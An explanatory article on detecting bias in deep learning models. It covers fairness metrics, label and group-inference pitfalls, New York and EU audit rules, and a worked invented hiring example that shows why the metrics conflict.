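# Detecting Bias in Deep Learning Models: Fairness Metrics, Statistical Tests, Counterfactual Tests and Human Review

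## What bias in a trained model means and how it is looked for

Bias in a machine learning model, as auditors and regulators use the word, means that the model systematically treats some groups of people differently from others. The groups are defined by a protected attribute, which is a trait such as sex, race or age that is being examined for unequal treatment. Bias is a concern wherever a model's output helps decide something about a person, such as whether they get a job interview, a loan or a second look from a radiologist. Deep learning models (neural networks with many layers of adjustable numbers, fitted to large sets of examples) are harder to check than older statistical models because they can infer a person's group from data that doesn't record it.

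*Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening* (Parasurama and Sedoc, 2021) describes the best-known case from hiring. In 2018, Amazon was criticised for a résumé screening tool that reportedly rated men above women, even though gender was not one of its inputs. The tool had learned from past hiring decisions, which favoured men, and men's résumés are worded differently from women's, with words like "executed" and "captured" appearing more often.

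### From score to decision

A classifier sorts inputs into classes, here always two, such as invite or reject, or disease or no disease. A neural network first turns the input into numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel. Each layer combines the numbers from the layer before, and the last layer outputs a single number, the score. A higher score means a stronger prediction of the positive class. Someone sets a threshold, such as 0.5, and every input that scores at least that much gets the positive decision. Training adjusts the network until its scores fit the labels. Labels are the recorded outcomes that the model has to predict, and a checker later evaluates the model against them.

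It helps to examine a model's scores separately from the threshold that turns them into decisions. Suppose a model ranks qualified above unqualified people equally well in two groups, but one group's scores are all slightly higher. If both groups share one threshold, the higher-scoring group gets more positive decisions, for qualified and unqualified people alike. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, found roughly this pattern in 117 chest X-ray classifiers. Within each of two hospitals, no difference in ranking quality between race groups was statistically significant, that is, larger than chance would readily produce. But false alarm rates at the shared threshold differed significantly in 107 of the models at one hospital, by a median of 12 per 100 X-rays without the finding, and in 54 at the other, by a median of 6. Retraining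 such a model might be the wrong fix, because the problem may lie in the threshold.

### An invented example

The following example is invented, and its numbers stay the same from here on. A company uses a network to score job applications from their text. It invites applicants who score at or above a threshold and rejects the rest. All applicants, invited or not, later take a skills test, and those who pass count as qualified. The test result is the label. Each applicant belongs to Group A or Group B, which can stand for any protected attribute. The checker knows each applicant's group, but the network never receives that information.

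| | Qualified, invited | Qualified, rejected | Unqualified, invited | Unqualified, rejected | All applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 400 | 100 | 100 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Group B | 90 | 30 | 42 | 238 | 400 |

Real employers rarely have such a table because they seldom test the people they turn away. The example assumes we know how those people would have performed, so that a checker can count every kind of error.

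### Three meanings of bias

Someone who calls the company's network biased could mean that outcomes are unequal, with one group getting invitations more often than the other. A checker can look for this kind of bias using only the decisions and the group memberships, without labels.

The complaint could also be that the network makes unequal errors, wrongly rejecting qualified people or wrongly inviting unqualified ones more often in one group than in another. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, define bias this way, as a difference in performance for or against a subpopulation. They were concerned about models that label sick patients healthy, because those patients then miss treatment.

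In the remaining sense, bias means that the decision depends on the protected attribute, so that an applicant from Group B would have received a different decision as a member of Group A with everything else unchanged. The table of counts cannot show whether this is true, because it records each applicant in only one group.

*Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact* (Zafar, Valera and colleagues, 2016) uses a toy case to show that these can differ completely. Three men and three women walk down a street, and two of the men and two of the women are armed. A classifier uses two clues, a bulge in the clothing and closeness to a crime scene, to decide whom the police should stop.

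- One classifier gives the same decision to any man and woman with the same clues, so it does not depend on gender. Yet it stops all three men and only two of the women, and it misses one armed woman and no armed man.
- Another stops two men and two women. It misses one armed person of each sex and wrongly stops the one unarmed person of each sex, so outcomes and errors are both equal. But of a man and a woman with identical clues, a bulge and no crime scene nearby, it stops only the woman.

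A checker who compared only group counts would pass the second classifier.

The dispute over which meaning of bias deserves the most weight is partly about whether the labels can be trusted. Zafar and colleagues argue that when one can find out who was actually armed or qualified, unequal outcomes are a misleading sign of bias, since a real difference between the groups may explain them. When the only labels are past human decisions that may have been prejudiced, comparing errors measured against those labels means little, and unequal outcomes are more useful to examine.

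Zafar and colleagues define the absence of dependence as P(ŷ | x, z) = P(ŷ | x), meaning that once the other inputs x are known, learning the protected attribute z does not change the probability of the decision ŷ. Any network that never receives z meets this condition automatically, but it may still receive a proxy, an input feature that carries information about the attribute without naming it, such as membership of a women's chess club. *Are Two Heads the Same as One* (2022) argues that, for photographs, claiming a model cannot discriminate because it was given no race or sex field amounts to claiming that nobody can discriminate on appearance. That seems right, so a serious test of dependence must also check for proxies.

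Zafar and colleagues call the three notions disparate impact, disparate mistreatment and disparate treatment. The plain descriptions are safer, because disparate impact and disparate treatment are terms from American discrimination law whose legal meanings do not fit models exactly. *On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions* (2019) points out that disparate treatment in law depends on whether someone intended to discriminate, and that it is unclear whether the concept applies to software at all.

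The word "bias" also has technical senses that are outside the scope of this section. In statistics, the bias of an estimator is the difference between its average value over repeated samples and the true value. *Bias in Data-driven AI Systems* (2020) mentions inductive bias, the assumptions built into a learning method, such as a preference for simple hypotheses. Neither sense implies that anyone is treated worse. Removing statistical error also does not guarantee fairness. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) distinguishes a mismatch between the training sample and the world as it is from societal bias, which already exists in the world and would be reproduced by a perfectly accurate sample.

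### Why the outputs do not show the cause

If the checker finds that Group B fares worse, several causes could have produced the same table. Recruiters may have been prejudiced and the network learned from their decisions, or the training set may have held few applications from Group B. The skills test may reward something that Group B had less chance to learn, in which case the label is at fault, or the training procedure may have mainly fitted the larger group. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) divides such faults in data into historical, measurement and representation bias, and notes that an analyst generally does not know which is present. Any interpretation of the data depends on assumptions made beforehand.

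Bias can also come from the data and the model together. Parasurama and Sedoc argue that the bias in the Amazon case required both a biased hiring record and a model able to tell men's résumés from women's. Someone who finds bias therefore still has to look for its cause to know what to repair.

### No column to delete

An engineer can delete a column such as sex from a spreadsheet, but a model may still infer that information from the remaining data. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) report in *Bias in vital signs* that models can learn patients' race or ethnicity from vital signs alone. Raw text and images have no such column to delete, and the network builds its own unlabelled features from them, layer by layer.

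Parasurama and Sedoc trained models to guess an applicant's gender from a résumé after removing names, gendered words such as "waitress", and hobbies. From 709,000 résumés sent to American IT firms, they matched 174,000 men with as many women of similar experience, education and skills. They scored the guesses by AUROC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A simple model based on word frequencies reached 0.75. A neural network that uses the context of each word reached 0.82 on the same text.

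Deleting more words helped, but the researchers had to remove the 40,000 most gender-predictive features to bring the network's score down to 0.54, and the résumés had become less useful for screening well before that point. The method may also work less well than the 0.54 suggests, because the researchers did not retrain the gender model after each deletion, and a retrained model might have found other signs of gender.

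How much an anonymised résumé reveals about a protected attribute depends on the attribute and the setting. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) added languages, hobbies and volunteering to anonymised synthetic résumés for jobs in Singapore. Language models inferred ethnicity almost perfectly, mainly from the languages listed. The added markers were deliberately stereotyped, so this result is probably near the upper end of what such résumés reveal. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) had language models write German résumés from identical profiles under different names, then removed the names and neutralised gendered nouns. Gender could still be inferred from small differences in the choice of equivalent words, but ethnicity only weakly.

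### Race in X-rays

A model that is not given a patient's race may still be able to infer it from medical images. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) trained standard networks to predict patients' self-reported race from such images. The networks reached an AUROC between 0.91 and 0.99 on chest X-rays from hospitals that had supplied no training data. Radiologists had widely assumed the task was nearly impossible.

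The team tested several other explanations for the result. Body mass index alone gave 0.55, and age, sex, disease and body build together gave about 0.65. Blanking out regions did not remove the signal, and one ninth of the image was usually enough to detect it. Predictions still worked on images filtered so heavily that the team's radiologists could not tell they were X-rays.

Later work has confirmed that models can predict race from medical images but disputed how they do it. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, review studies in which a count of grey levels was enough to predict race, and in which the patient's position relative to the machine contributed substantially. For heart ultrasound, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) reports good predictions of age and sex but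 poor predictions of race, which did not carry over well between institutions. *An investigation into the causes of race bias* (2025) reports that the signal for race in heart MRI lies mostly outside the heart, in fat under the skin and in image artefacts. Outside radiology, Chen, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology*, examined 1.3 million tissue slides from 25 organs and found an average AUROC of 0.83 for sex, 0.73 for age group and 0.66 for race.

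A network's ability to predict race does not show that a network trained to find disease relies on race. Gichoya and colleagues wrote that models appear to use this ability, but their study established no new gaps in performance. Later evidence is mixed. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained many disease classifiers and found that those whose internal features carried more demographic information also had larger error gaps, with a correlation of 0.71 for race in detecting fluid around the lungs. This suggests that the classifiers use demographic information, though something else could drive both. However, Sutariya and Petersen cite work in which disease models carried about as much racial information as a network trained on everyday photographs, which makes it unlikely that the disease models learned a racial shortcut.

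Interventions give stronger evidence than correlations about what a model uses. Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap*, erased the directions that encode age and sex from the features of six medical image models, and disease predictions got worse. The models could have been using age as a shortcut, but it could equally be that the disease changes the eye in the same way as ageing, so that erasing age also erases signs of disease. To separate these explanations, Sharma paired sick patients with healthy ones of the same age and, where there were enough patients, the same sex. Among these pairs the loss almost disappeared, as expected if the models had been using a link between demographics and diagnosis. This is decent evidence that the models used age and sex. Whether models use race, which Sharma did not test, is less settled.

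### Four ways of looking

Checkers have four main methods, and each answers a different question about the company's network.

Group metrics measure the size and direction of the gap in decisions or errors between groups.

Statistical tests address whether a gap of that size could easily have arisen by chance, given that Group B has only 400 applicants.

In a counterfactual test, the checker alters the protected attribute in an application, or the words that signal it, and runs the network again with everything else unchanged. If the decision changes, it depended on the altered attribute or words.

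In human review, people read applications, decisions and sometimes explanations to look for unfair treatment that nobody had thought to measure.

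## Choosing the decision, the labels and the groups to test

Before measuring anything, an auditor has to choose which decision to examine, which label to compare it with and how to sort people into groups. A poor choice can make a bias impossible to detect later.

### Which output counts as the decision

A checker can examine the model's score, the decision that follows from the threshold, or what the organisation finally does, and the results can differ. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a job, and 50 from each group score above the overall median, so the scores look even by that measure. But if the employer interviews only the ten highest scorers, and eight of them come from one group, people in the other group are a quarter as likely to get an interview. The checker should therefore use the employer's threshold, or several thresholds if different offices set their own.

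Staff may also not follow the model's recommendation. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a commercial algorithm that American hospitals and insurers use to find patients for care management, which gives people with complex illnesses extra nursing and easier access to appointments. At the hospital in the study, the system automatically flagged patients in the top 3% of scores for enrolment. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who saw more of each patient's records and considered whether the programme would help. Enrolled patients made up only 1.3% of the yearly records, so being flagged did not always lead to enrolment.

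To see whether the doctors had changed the racial balance, the researchers simulated random enrolment among patients with similar scores. The simulated group was 18.3% Black, compared with 19.2% of the patients actually enrolled. The researchers interpret the difference as doctors correcting a small part of the algorithm's bias, but chance could easily explain it, according to their own statistical test (P = 0.83). The score was a fair guide to the programme's racial make-up here, but it would be a poor guide in an organisation where staff override the model mostly for one group.

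### When the label measures the wrong thing

The bias in that algorithm came from its label. Hospitals wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the developers had trained the algorithm to predict how much each patient's care would cost in the following year. Its inputs came from the previous year's insurance claims and included age, sex, diagnoses, medication and past costs, but not race. Cost was a defensible choice because sicker people generally need more care, insurers record spending precisely, and one aim of the programme was to save money.

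Spending, however, depends on whether people get care as well as whether they need it. Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients and found that Black patients cost $1,801 less a year on average than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The researchers suggest several possible reasons, including practical barriers to getting care, discrimination, and lower trust in the health system. Whatever the reason, an accurate prediction of cost will underestimate how ill Black patients are. At the score where automatic flagging began, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. At equal scores, Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia.

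The algorithm looked fair when checked only against cost, the label it predicted. At the median score, Black patients went on to have costs of $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

The researchers measured the effect of the label in two ways, with results that are easy to confuse. One was a simulation in which they replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. This raised the Black share of automatically flagged patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The increase shows the size of the disparity, but a better model might not match it, because the simulation used patients' actual conditions and a model has to predict them.

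They also trained three new models that differed only in the label. When the label was total cost, 14.1% of the patients in the top 3% of scores were Black. Predicting only avoidable costs, from emergency visits and hospital stays, raised the share to 21.0%, and predicting the number of active chronic conditions raised it to 26.7%. The chronic-conditions model was worse than the total-cost model at finding expensive patients, since its top 3% accounted for 12.1% of all costs, against 16.5%. But it was better at finding sick patients, since its top 3% had 14.8% of all active chronic conditions, against 10.5%.

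The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. It then worked with the researchers to try a label that combined health and cost. With this label, the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at equal scores fell by 84%.

### Why error rates miss a biased label

Error rates compare a model's decisions with the recorded label. They don't use the outcome the organisation cares about, so they can't detect when the label measures that outcome badly.

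Suppose the invented company's skills test judged Group A correctly but relied on software that Group B had less chance to learn. Of the 280 Group B applicants who failed, 60 could do the job, and the network invited 10 of those and rejected 50. According to the labels, the network invited 90 of the 120 qualified applicants in Group B, or 75%, compared with 80% in Group A. It actually invited 100 of the 180 Group B applicants who could do the job, or 56%. The checker would report a gap of 5 percentage points when the real gap was 24.

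Improving the network would not help, because even a network that predicted the test results perfectly would reject all 60 of those applicants. It would also show no errors in either group when measured against the recorded labels.

To find this kind of bias, the checker needs another measure of the outcome, one without the label's flaw. Obermeyer and colleagues had diagnoses and laboratory results as well as costs, so they could check whether Black and White patients with the same score were equally sick. The company might compare test results with later performance at work.

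The second measure may also be flawed. Patients who see doctors less often receive fewer diagnoses, so a count of chronic conditions could understate how ill Black patients were. In hiring, supervisors' ratings may reflect their prejudices. If two imperfect measures give different results for a group, the checker at least learns that the choice of label matters and needs to be justified.

### When only accepted people have outcomes

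The invented company tests everyone, but most organisations learn the outcome only for people they accept, which researchers call the selective labels problem. A bank, for example, never finds out whether the people it turned down would have repaid their loans.

If the company tested only the applicants it invited, the checker would lose the half of the table that covers rejected applicants. Among those invited, 400 of the 500 in Group A passed (80%), as did 90 of the 132 in Group B (68%). Group B's lower pass rate makes the network appear more lenient towards that group. Yet the network turned away 25% of the qualified applicants in Group B and only 20% of those in Group A, and the checker could not calculate either rate without test results for the rejected applicants.

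Treating everyone rejected as unqualified makes this worse, because the network then appears never to have rejected a qualified person from either group. Without any assumption, the checker can conclude very little, because any number of the 268 rejected applicants in Group B might have been qualified. The share of qualified Group B applicants who were invited could then be anywhere from 25% to 100%.

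There are some partial remedies:

- The checker can estimate how rejected people would have done from accepted people who resemble them. This works badly for a model with a strict threshold, because nobody with a low score was accepted and the estimate has to extrapolate. If humans made the decisions, they may have noticed something in an interview that the records leave out.
- If applications reach recruiters at random and some recruiters are more lenient, the outcomes of the people whom only lenient recruiters accept indicate how some of the stricter recruiters' rejects would have done. The method cannot help with people whom every recruiter rejects.
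- The organisation can accept, or at least test, a random sample of the people it would normally reject. Testing a random quarter of the 268, which is 67 people, should turn up seven or eight who pass. Multiplying by four gives about 30, the true number.

The random sample is the most trustworthy of these because it does not depend on guesses about why people were rejected. It costs little for a skills test, but a bank would have to make loans it expects to lose money on, and may refuse.

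A decision can also change the outcome that the checker later uses as a label. If extra nursing keeps a patient out of hospital, a correct prediction of serious illness may look like a false alarm. Obermeyer and colleagues ran several checks to rule out a large effect of this kind on their health measures.

### How people are sorted into groups

Checkers usually learn people's groups from their own answers, from their names and addresses, or from their appearance.

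Self-report is normally the best record of how people identify. Its main weakness is that many people skip the question, and they may differ from those who answer. It also requires a rule for people who give more than one answer. Obermeyer and colleagues counted any patient who identified as Black as Black, including those who also gave another race. This rule is clear, but as they acknowledge, it prevents any study of people with mixed identities.

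When self-reports are missing, a checker can estimate the group from other information. A common American method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines census figures on surnames with figures on where people live:

P(group | surname, area) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(area | group)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose 30% of people with a certain surname belong to Group B, and the applicant's area is home to 4% of all Group B members and 1% of all Group A members. The weight for Group B is 0.3 × 0.04 = 0.012, and for Group A it is 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007. Dividing 0.012 by the total of 0.019 gives the applicant a 63% chance of belonging to Group B. The formula assumes that, within a group, people's surnames are unrelated to where they live. It also works poorly where the groups share surnames and neighbourhoods.

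Mistakes in this step can shrink or enlarge the measured gap. Suppose an inference method puts 100 members of Group A into Group B and 100 members of Group B into Group A. The table shows the resulting selection rates, the share of each group that the company invites.

| | Group A | Group B | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| True groups | 50% | 33% | 17 |
| Mistakes unrelated to the decision | 48% | 37% | 11 |
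| Mistakes more common among invited members of Group B | 51% | 31% | 21 |

In the middle row, the mistakes mix the groups and make the gap look about a third smaller than it is. In the last row, 60 of the 100 misplaced members of Group B had received invitations. This could happen if members of Group B who live in mostly Group A areas are both harder to identify and more likely to be invited. Counting them in Group A makes the gap look larger than it is.

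The accuracy of inferred groups varies so much between settings that a figure from one study is a poor guide to another, as the Singapore and German résumé studies showed for ethnicity. A checker who plans to infer groups should first ask a random sample of people how they identify and compare their answers with the inferred groups. The checker should count mistakes separately for accepted and rejected people, because overall accuracy does not show which way the mistakes will shift the measured gap between groups.

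For photographs, people or another model may label each person's group by appearance. These labels record how a person looks to others, which is arguably appropriate when the concern is that a model's output depends on appearance. They can differ from how the person identifies, and two people may label the same photograph differently. The labelling may also fail on the same images as the model under test. If bad lighting makes a face hard both to classify by race and to recognise, the model's failures will tend to be counted in the wrong group, and its error rate for the correct group will look too low.

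### New York's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, is an example of these choices in practice. Employers that use automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotion must have an independent auditor examine the tools every year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates.

For a tool that selects people, the auditor reports the selection rate of each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two. For a tool that only scores people, the auditor reports the share of each group that scores above the sample's median, even if the employer uses a much higher threshold. A group's impact ratio is its rate divided by the highest rate of any group. The law sets no minimum ratio, but auditors often refer to the four-fifths rule, an American guideline that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of discrimination. These calculations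 don't use labels, so they cannot detect unequal errors. The law also doesn't require audits to cover age or disability.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected the 116 audits they could find up to early November 2024. In 53% of them, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. These low ratios all came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, and none from comparisons by sex alone.

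Readers may learn little about a particular employer from the ratios. Auditors may pool data from several employers and from different jobs, so an employer can publish an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. Readers often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit.

When there is too little real data for a statistically significant audit, the law permits "test data", which it defines as any data other than records of the tool's real use. About 16% of the audit reports used test data. In one case the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, so the audit could not show how the tool treats real applicants. In another, the test data gave every group the same selection rate.

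### How missing data can turn a pass into a failure

Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. In several audits, the applicants with missing information far outnumbered the rest. The law requires auditors to exclude these people from the ratios and report how many they excluded. Auditors may also omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

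The researchers worked out how much the missing applicants could matter. Suppose an audit includes *n* known members of a group, of whom the tool selected *s*, and there are *x* applicants whose group is unknown. If all the unknown applicants belonged to this group, its selection rate would lie between these limits:

s / (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (n + x)

If 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 men and 40 women advance, the impact ratio for women is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8, which just satisfies the four-fifths rule. Another 20 applicants of unknown sex could change that result. If all 20 were women and none advanced, the women's selection rate would fall to 40 out of 120, or 33%, and the tool would fail the four-fifths rule with an impact ratio of 0.67. If all 20 were women and all advanced, the women's rate would rise to 50% and the ratio would be 1.

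When Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to the published audits, they found that 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that this is an extreme case, because the unknown applicants are unlikely all to belong to one group. The figure fell to 28% when the unknown applicants were assumed to have the same mix of groups as the known ones, but the researchers doubt this assumption too, since people who withhold their race or sex may differ from those who give it. Neither percentage estimates how many tools fail, but together they show that many of the passing ratios might be below 0.8 if the unknown applicants were counted.

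Auditors may not know the sex of those 20 applicants, but they often have the tool's decisions about them, which could narrow the range. If 9 advanced and 11 did not, the lowest possible rate for women would be 40 out of 111, and the ratio would be 0.72 instead of 0.67, with the men's rate again unchanged. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors report selection rates for people of unknown group for this reason.

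### Weak enforcement in New York

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged it "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's account of the review, reports that the department found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

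The department relied mainly on complaints to find violations, but complaints often failed to reach it. When the comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline, 75% went to the wrong place. The department has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. These changes may help the department catch more employers who break the rules, but they do not address the pooled data, random test data or missing groups that the rules allow.

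### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act focuses more on the data behind a system. Article 10 applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as tools for screening job applications. Developers must examine their training, validation and test data for biases that are likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to illegal discrimination. They must also take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors.

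Article 10 also requires developers to state their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure. The developers of the care-management algorithm would have had to write down that they were using cost to stand for medical need, and someone could then have challenged that assumption. But the article doesn't specify a metric or how large a gap between groups is acceptable.

Finding out who belongs to which group is harder in the EU because its privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, restricts the use of sensitive information such as ethnicity. Article 10 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, made an exception for developers of high-risk systems who strictly need such information to detect and correct bias. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), amendments passed in 2026 extend the legal basis for some processing of this kind.

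Article 10 does not apply yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the same amendments, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* announcement gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as the invented company's network, and 2 August 2028 for systems that form part of a product.

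### The draft standard prEN 18283

European standards bodies are writing more detailed guidance, including a draft standard on bias, prEN 18283, dated November 2026. Developers who follow a standard that the EU has officially recognised for the Act are presumed to comply with the requirements it covers, but this does not yet apply to prEN 18283 because it is still a draft.

According to the project page of DIN, the German standards body, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the draft covers concepts, measures and requirements for assessing and treating bias, whether the bias comes from the data used to build or assess a system or from the design of the algorithm. The page's description does not name a metric or a threshold. It includes bias that is unwanted by the developer and the organisation using the system "according to their specification". If the final standard relies heavily on that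 specification, a developer could specify that the care-management algorithm should predict cost and then conclude that it had no unwanted bias.

An earlier European technical report, CEN-CENELEC's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24027:2023*, does name metrics, including demographic parity, which compares selection rates between groups, and equalised odds, which compares error rates. If a developer used cost as the label, they could calculate equalised odds for the care-management algorithm exactly as defined and still miss its bias.

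## Measuring gaps between groups

Measuring a gap takes little more than counting and division. The hard part is that there are several sensible things to count, and they can disagree about which group a model favours. The invented company's table gives five percentages for each group:

| | How to calculate it | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | qualified ÷ all applicants | 500 / 1,000 = 50% | 120 / 400 = 30% |
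| Selection rate | invited ÷ all applicants | 500 / 1,000 = 50% | 132 / 400 = 33% |
| True positive rate (TPR) | qualified and invited ÷ qualified | 400 / 500 = 80% | 90 / 120 = 75% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | unqualified and invited ÷ unqualified | 100 / 500 = 20% | 42 / 280 = 15% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | qualified and invited ÷ invited | 400 / 500 = 80% | 90 / 132 = 68.2% |

The base rate describes the applicants, and the other four measures describe what the network does with them. The selection rate and both error measures make the network look harsher towards Group B, since it invites a smaller share of the group's members, whether or not they are qualified. But the PPV, the pass rate among invited applicants, makes the network look more lenient towards Group B.

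In the formulas below, ŷ = 1 means the network invites an applicant, y = 1 means the applicant is qualified, and z is the applicant's group.

### Comparing selection rates

Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, means that the groups have equal selection rates:

P(ŷ = 1 | z = A) = P(ŷ = 1 | z = B)

Demographic parity holds when members of both groups get invitations equally often. Here they don't, and the gap is 17 percentage points. The impact ratio divides the lower rate by the higher, 0.33 / 0.50 = 0.66. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers demographic parity well suited to employment and admissions, where law or policy may call for equal proportions, but hard to justify when the task is to predict crime.

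Because these measures ignore the labels, they miss differences in how well the network chooses. Suppose the company kept Group A's decisions and invited 200 members of Group B by lottery. Both selection rates would be 50% and the impact ratio would be 1, but a qualified applicant would have an 80% chance of an invitation in Group A and only a 50% chance in Group B. A perfect network, which would invite every qualified applicant and nobody else, would fail because it would invite 50% of Group A and 30% of Group B.

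The impact ratio can also mislead when selection rates are very high or very low. An employer that invites 98% of one group and 95% of another has an impact ratio of 0.97, yet it rejects people from the second group two and a half times as often. Rates of 2% and 1% give a ratio of 0.5, even though the groups differ by only one percentage point. A checker should report both selection rates along with the ratio.

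### Comparing errors

Equal opportunity means that the groups have equal true positive rates:

P(ŷ = 1 | y = 1, z = A) = P(ŷ = 1 | y = 1, z = B)

This measure compares qualified people's chances of an invitation in the two groups. At the company, the rates are 80% in Group A and 75% in Group B. This five-point gap means that qualified people in Group B are wrongly rejected a quarter more often (25% compared with 20%).

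Equalised odds keeps this condition and adds the same one for unqualified people:

P(ŷ = 1 | y = 0, z = A) = P(ŷ = 1 | y = 0, z = B)

Here the rates are 20% and 15%, so the network fails this condition too. Hardt, Price and Srebro introduced both definitions in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning* (2018) explains that one motive for equalised odds is that a perfect classifier always satisfies it, even when base rates differ.

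Equal opportunity does not measure how a model treats people whose label is negative. For example, a fraud detection tool could satisfy it by flagging 80% of the fraudsters in each group for investigation, even if it also flagged every innocent member of one group. Equalised odds would reveal this disparity, but neither measure can detect biased labels.

A gap in error rates can also appear when a model treats similar people alike. If a larger share of qualified applicants are borderline cases in Group B than in Group A, the model will reject qualified applicants from Group B at a higher rate, even if it evaluates both groups' applications equally well.

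### Comparing what an invitation or a score means

Predictive parity starts from the decision and looks back at the label:

P(y = 1 | ŷ = 1, z = A) = P(y = 1 | ŷ = 1, z = B)

Predictive parity compares how likely an invited person is to be qualified in each group, which a recruiter might want to know. The company's figures are 80% for Group A and 68.2% for Group B. The comparison leaves out everyone the network rejects. If the network invited only ten members of Group B, and eight were qualified, Group B's figure would also be 80%, even though the network had rejected 112 of the group's 120 qualified people.

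Calibration applies the same idea to the score *s* before anyone sets a threshold. Chouldechova defines it as the condition that people with equal scores are equally likely to be truly positive, whatever their group:

P(y = 1 | s, z = A) = P(y = 1 | s, z = B) for every score s

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) uses a stricter version, in which the score must also equal that probability. If half the people who score 0.7 in each group are qualified, that score meets Chouldechova's definition but not the stricter one.

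A calibrated score can fail predictive parity. Suppose that every applicant the company invited scored either 0.875 or 0.5, with these results:

| | Scored 0.875 | of whom qualified | Scored 0.5 | of whom qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 400 | 350 | 100 | 50 |
| Group B | 64 | 56 | 68 | 34 |

In both groups, 87.5% of invited applicants with the higher score and 50% of those with the lower score are qualified, so their scores are calibrated even by the stricter definition. The PPV is still 80% for Group A and 68.2% for Group B, because just over half of the invited members of Group B had the lower score, compared with a fifth in Group A. A checker who saw only the PPVs might wrongly conclude that the network scored Group B too generously.

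Calibration can also miss serious bias. If the network gave all 400 members of Group B a score of 0.3, the score would be perfectly calibrated for the group, because 30% of them are qualified. But with a threshold of 0.5, the company would invite none of them. A developer could unintentionally produce a milder form of this by leaving out the information that separates strong applicants from weak ones in Group B.

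### Why the measures cannot all be equal

Chouldechova derived an equation that connects the error rates, the PPV and the base rate. Take a group of *n* people with base rate *p*. There are *pn* qualified people, and the network invites TPR × *pn* of them. Among the people it invites, the ratio of unqualified to qualified is (1 − PPV) / PPV, so the number of unqualified people invited is:

TPR × pn × (1 − PPV) / PPV

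The false positive rate is this number divided by the number of unqualified people, which is (1 − *p*)*n*. The *n* cancels:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR

The company's figures fit:

- Group A: 0.5 / 0.5 × 0.2 / 0.8 × 0.8 = 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20
- Group B: 0.3 / 0.7 × 0.318 / 0.682 × 0.75 = 0.429 × 0.467 × 0.75 = 0.15

The first factor depends only on the base rate and is 1 for Group A and 0.429 for Group B. If the two groups had the same PPV and true positive rate, Group B's false positive rate would have to be 0.429 times Group A's. The next table shows what would happen to Group B if the company matched it to Group A in different ways.

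| | Selection rate | TPR | FPR | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50% | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Group B now | 33% | 75% | 15% | 68.2% |
| Group B with Group A's error rates | 38% | 80% | 20% | 63.2% |
| Group B with Group A's TPR and PPV | 30% | 80% | 8.6% | 80% |
| Group B with Group A's selection rate, at best | 50% | 100% | 28.6% | 60% |

Equalising the error rates widens the gap in PPV. The last two rows would also require a network that is more accurate on Group B than the present one, and some of the gaps would remain even then.

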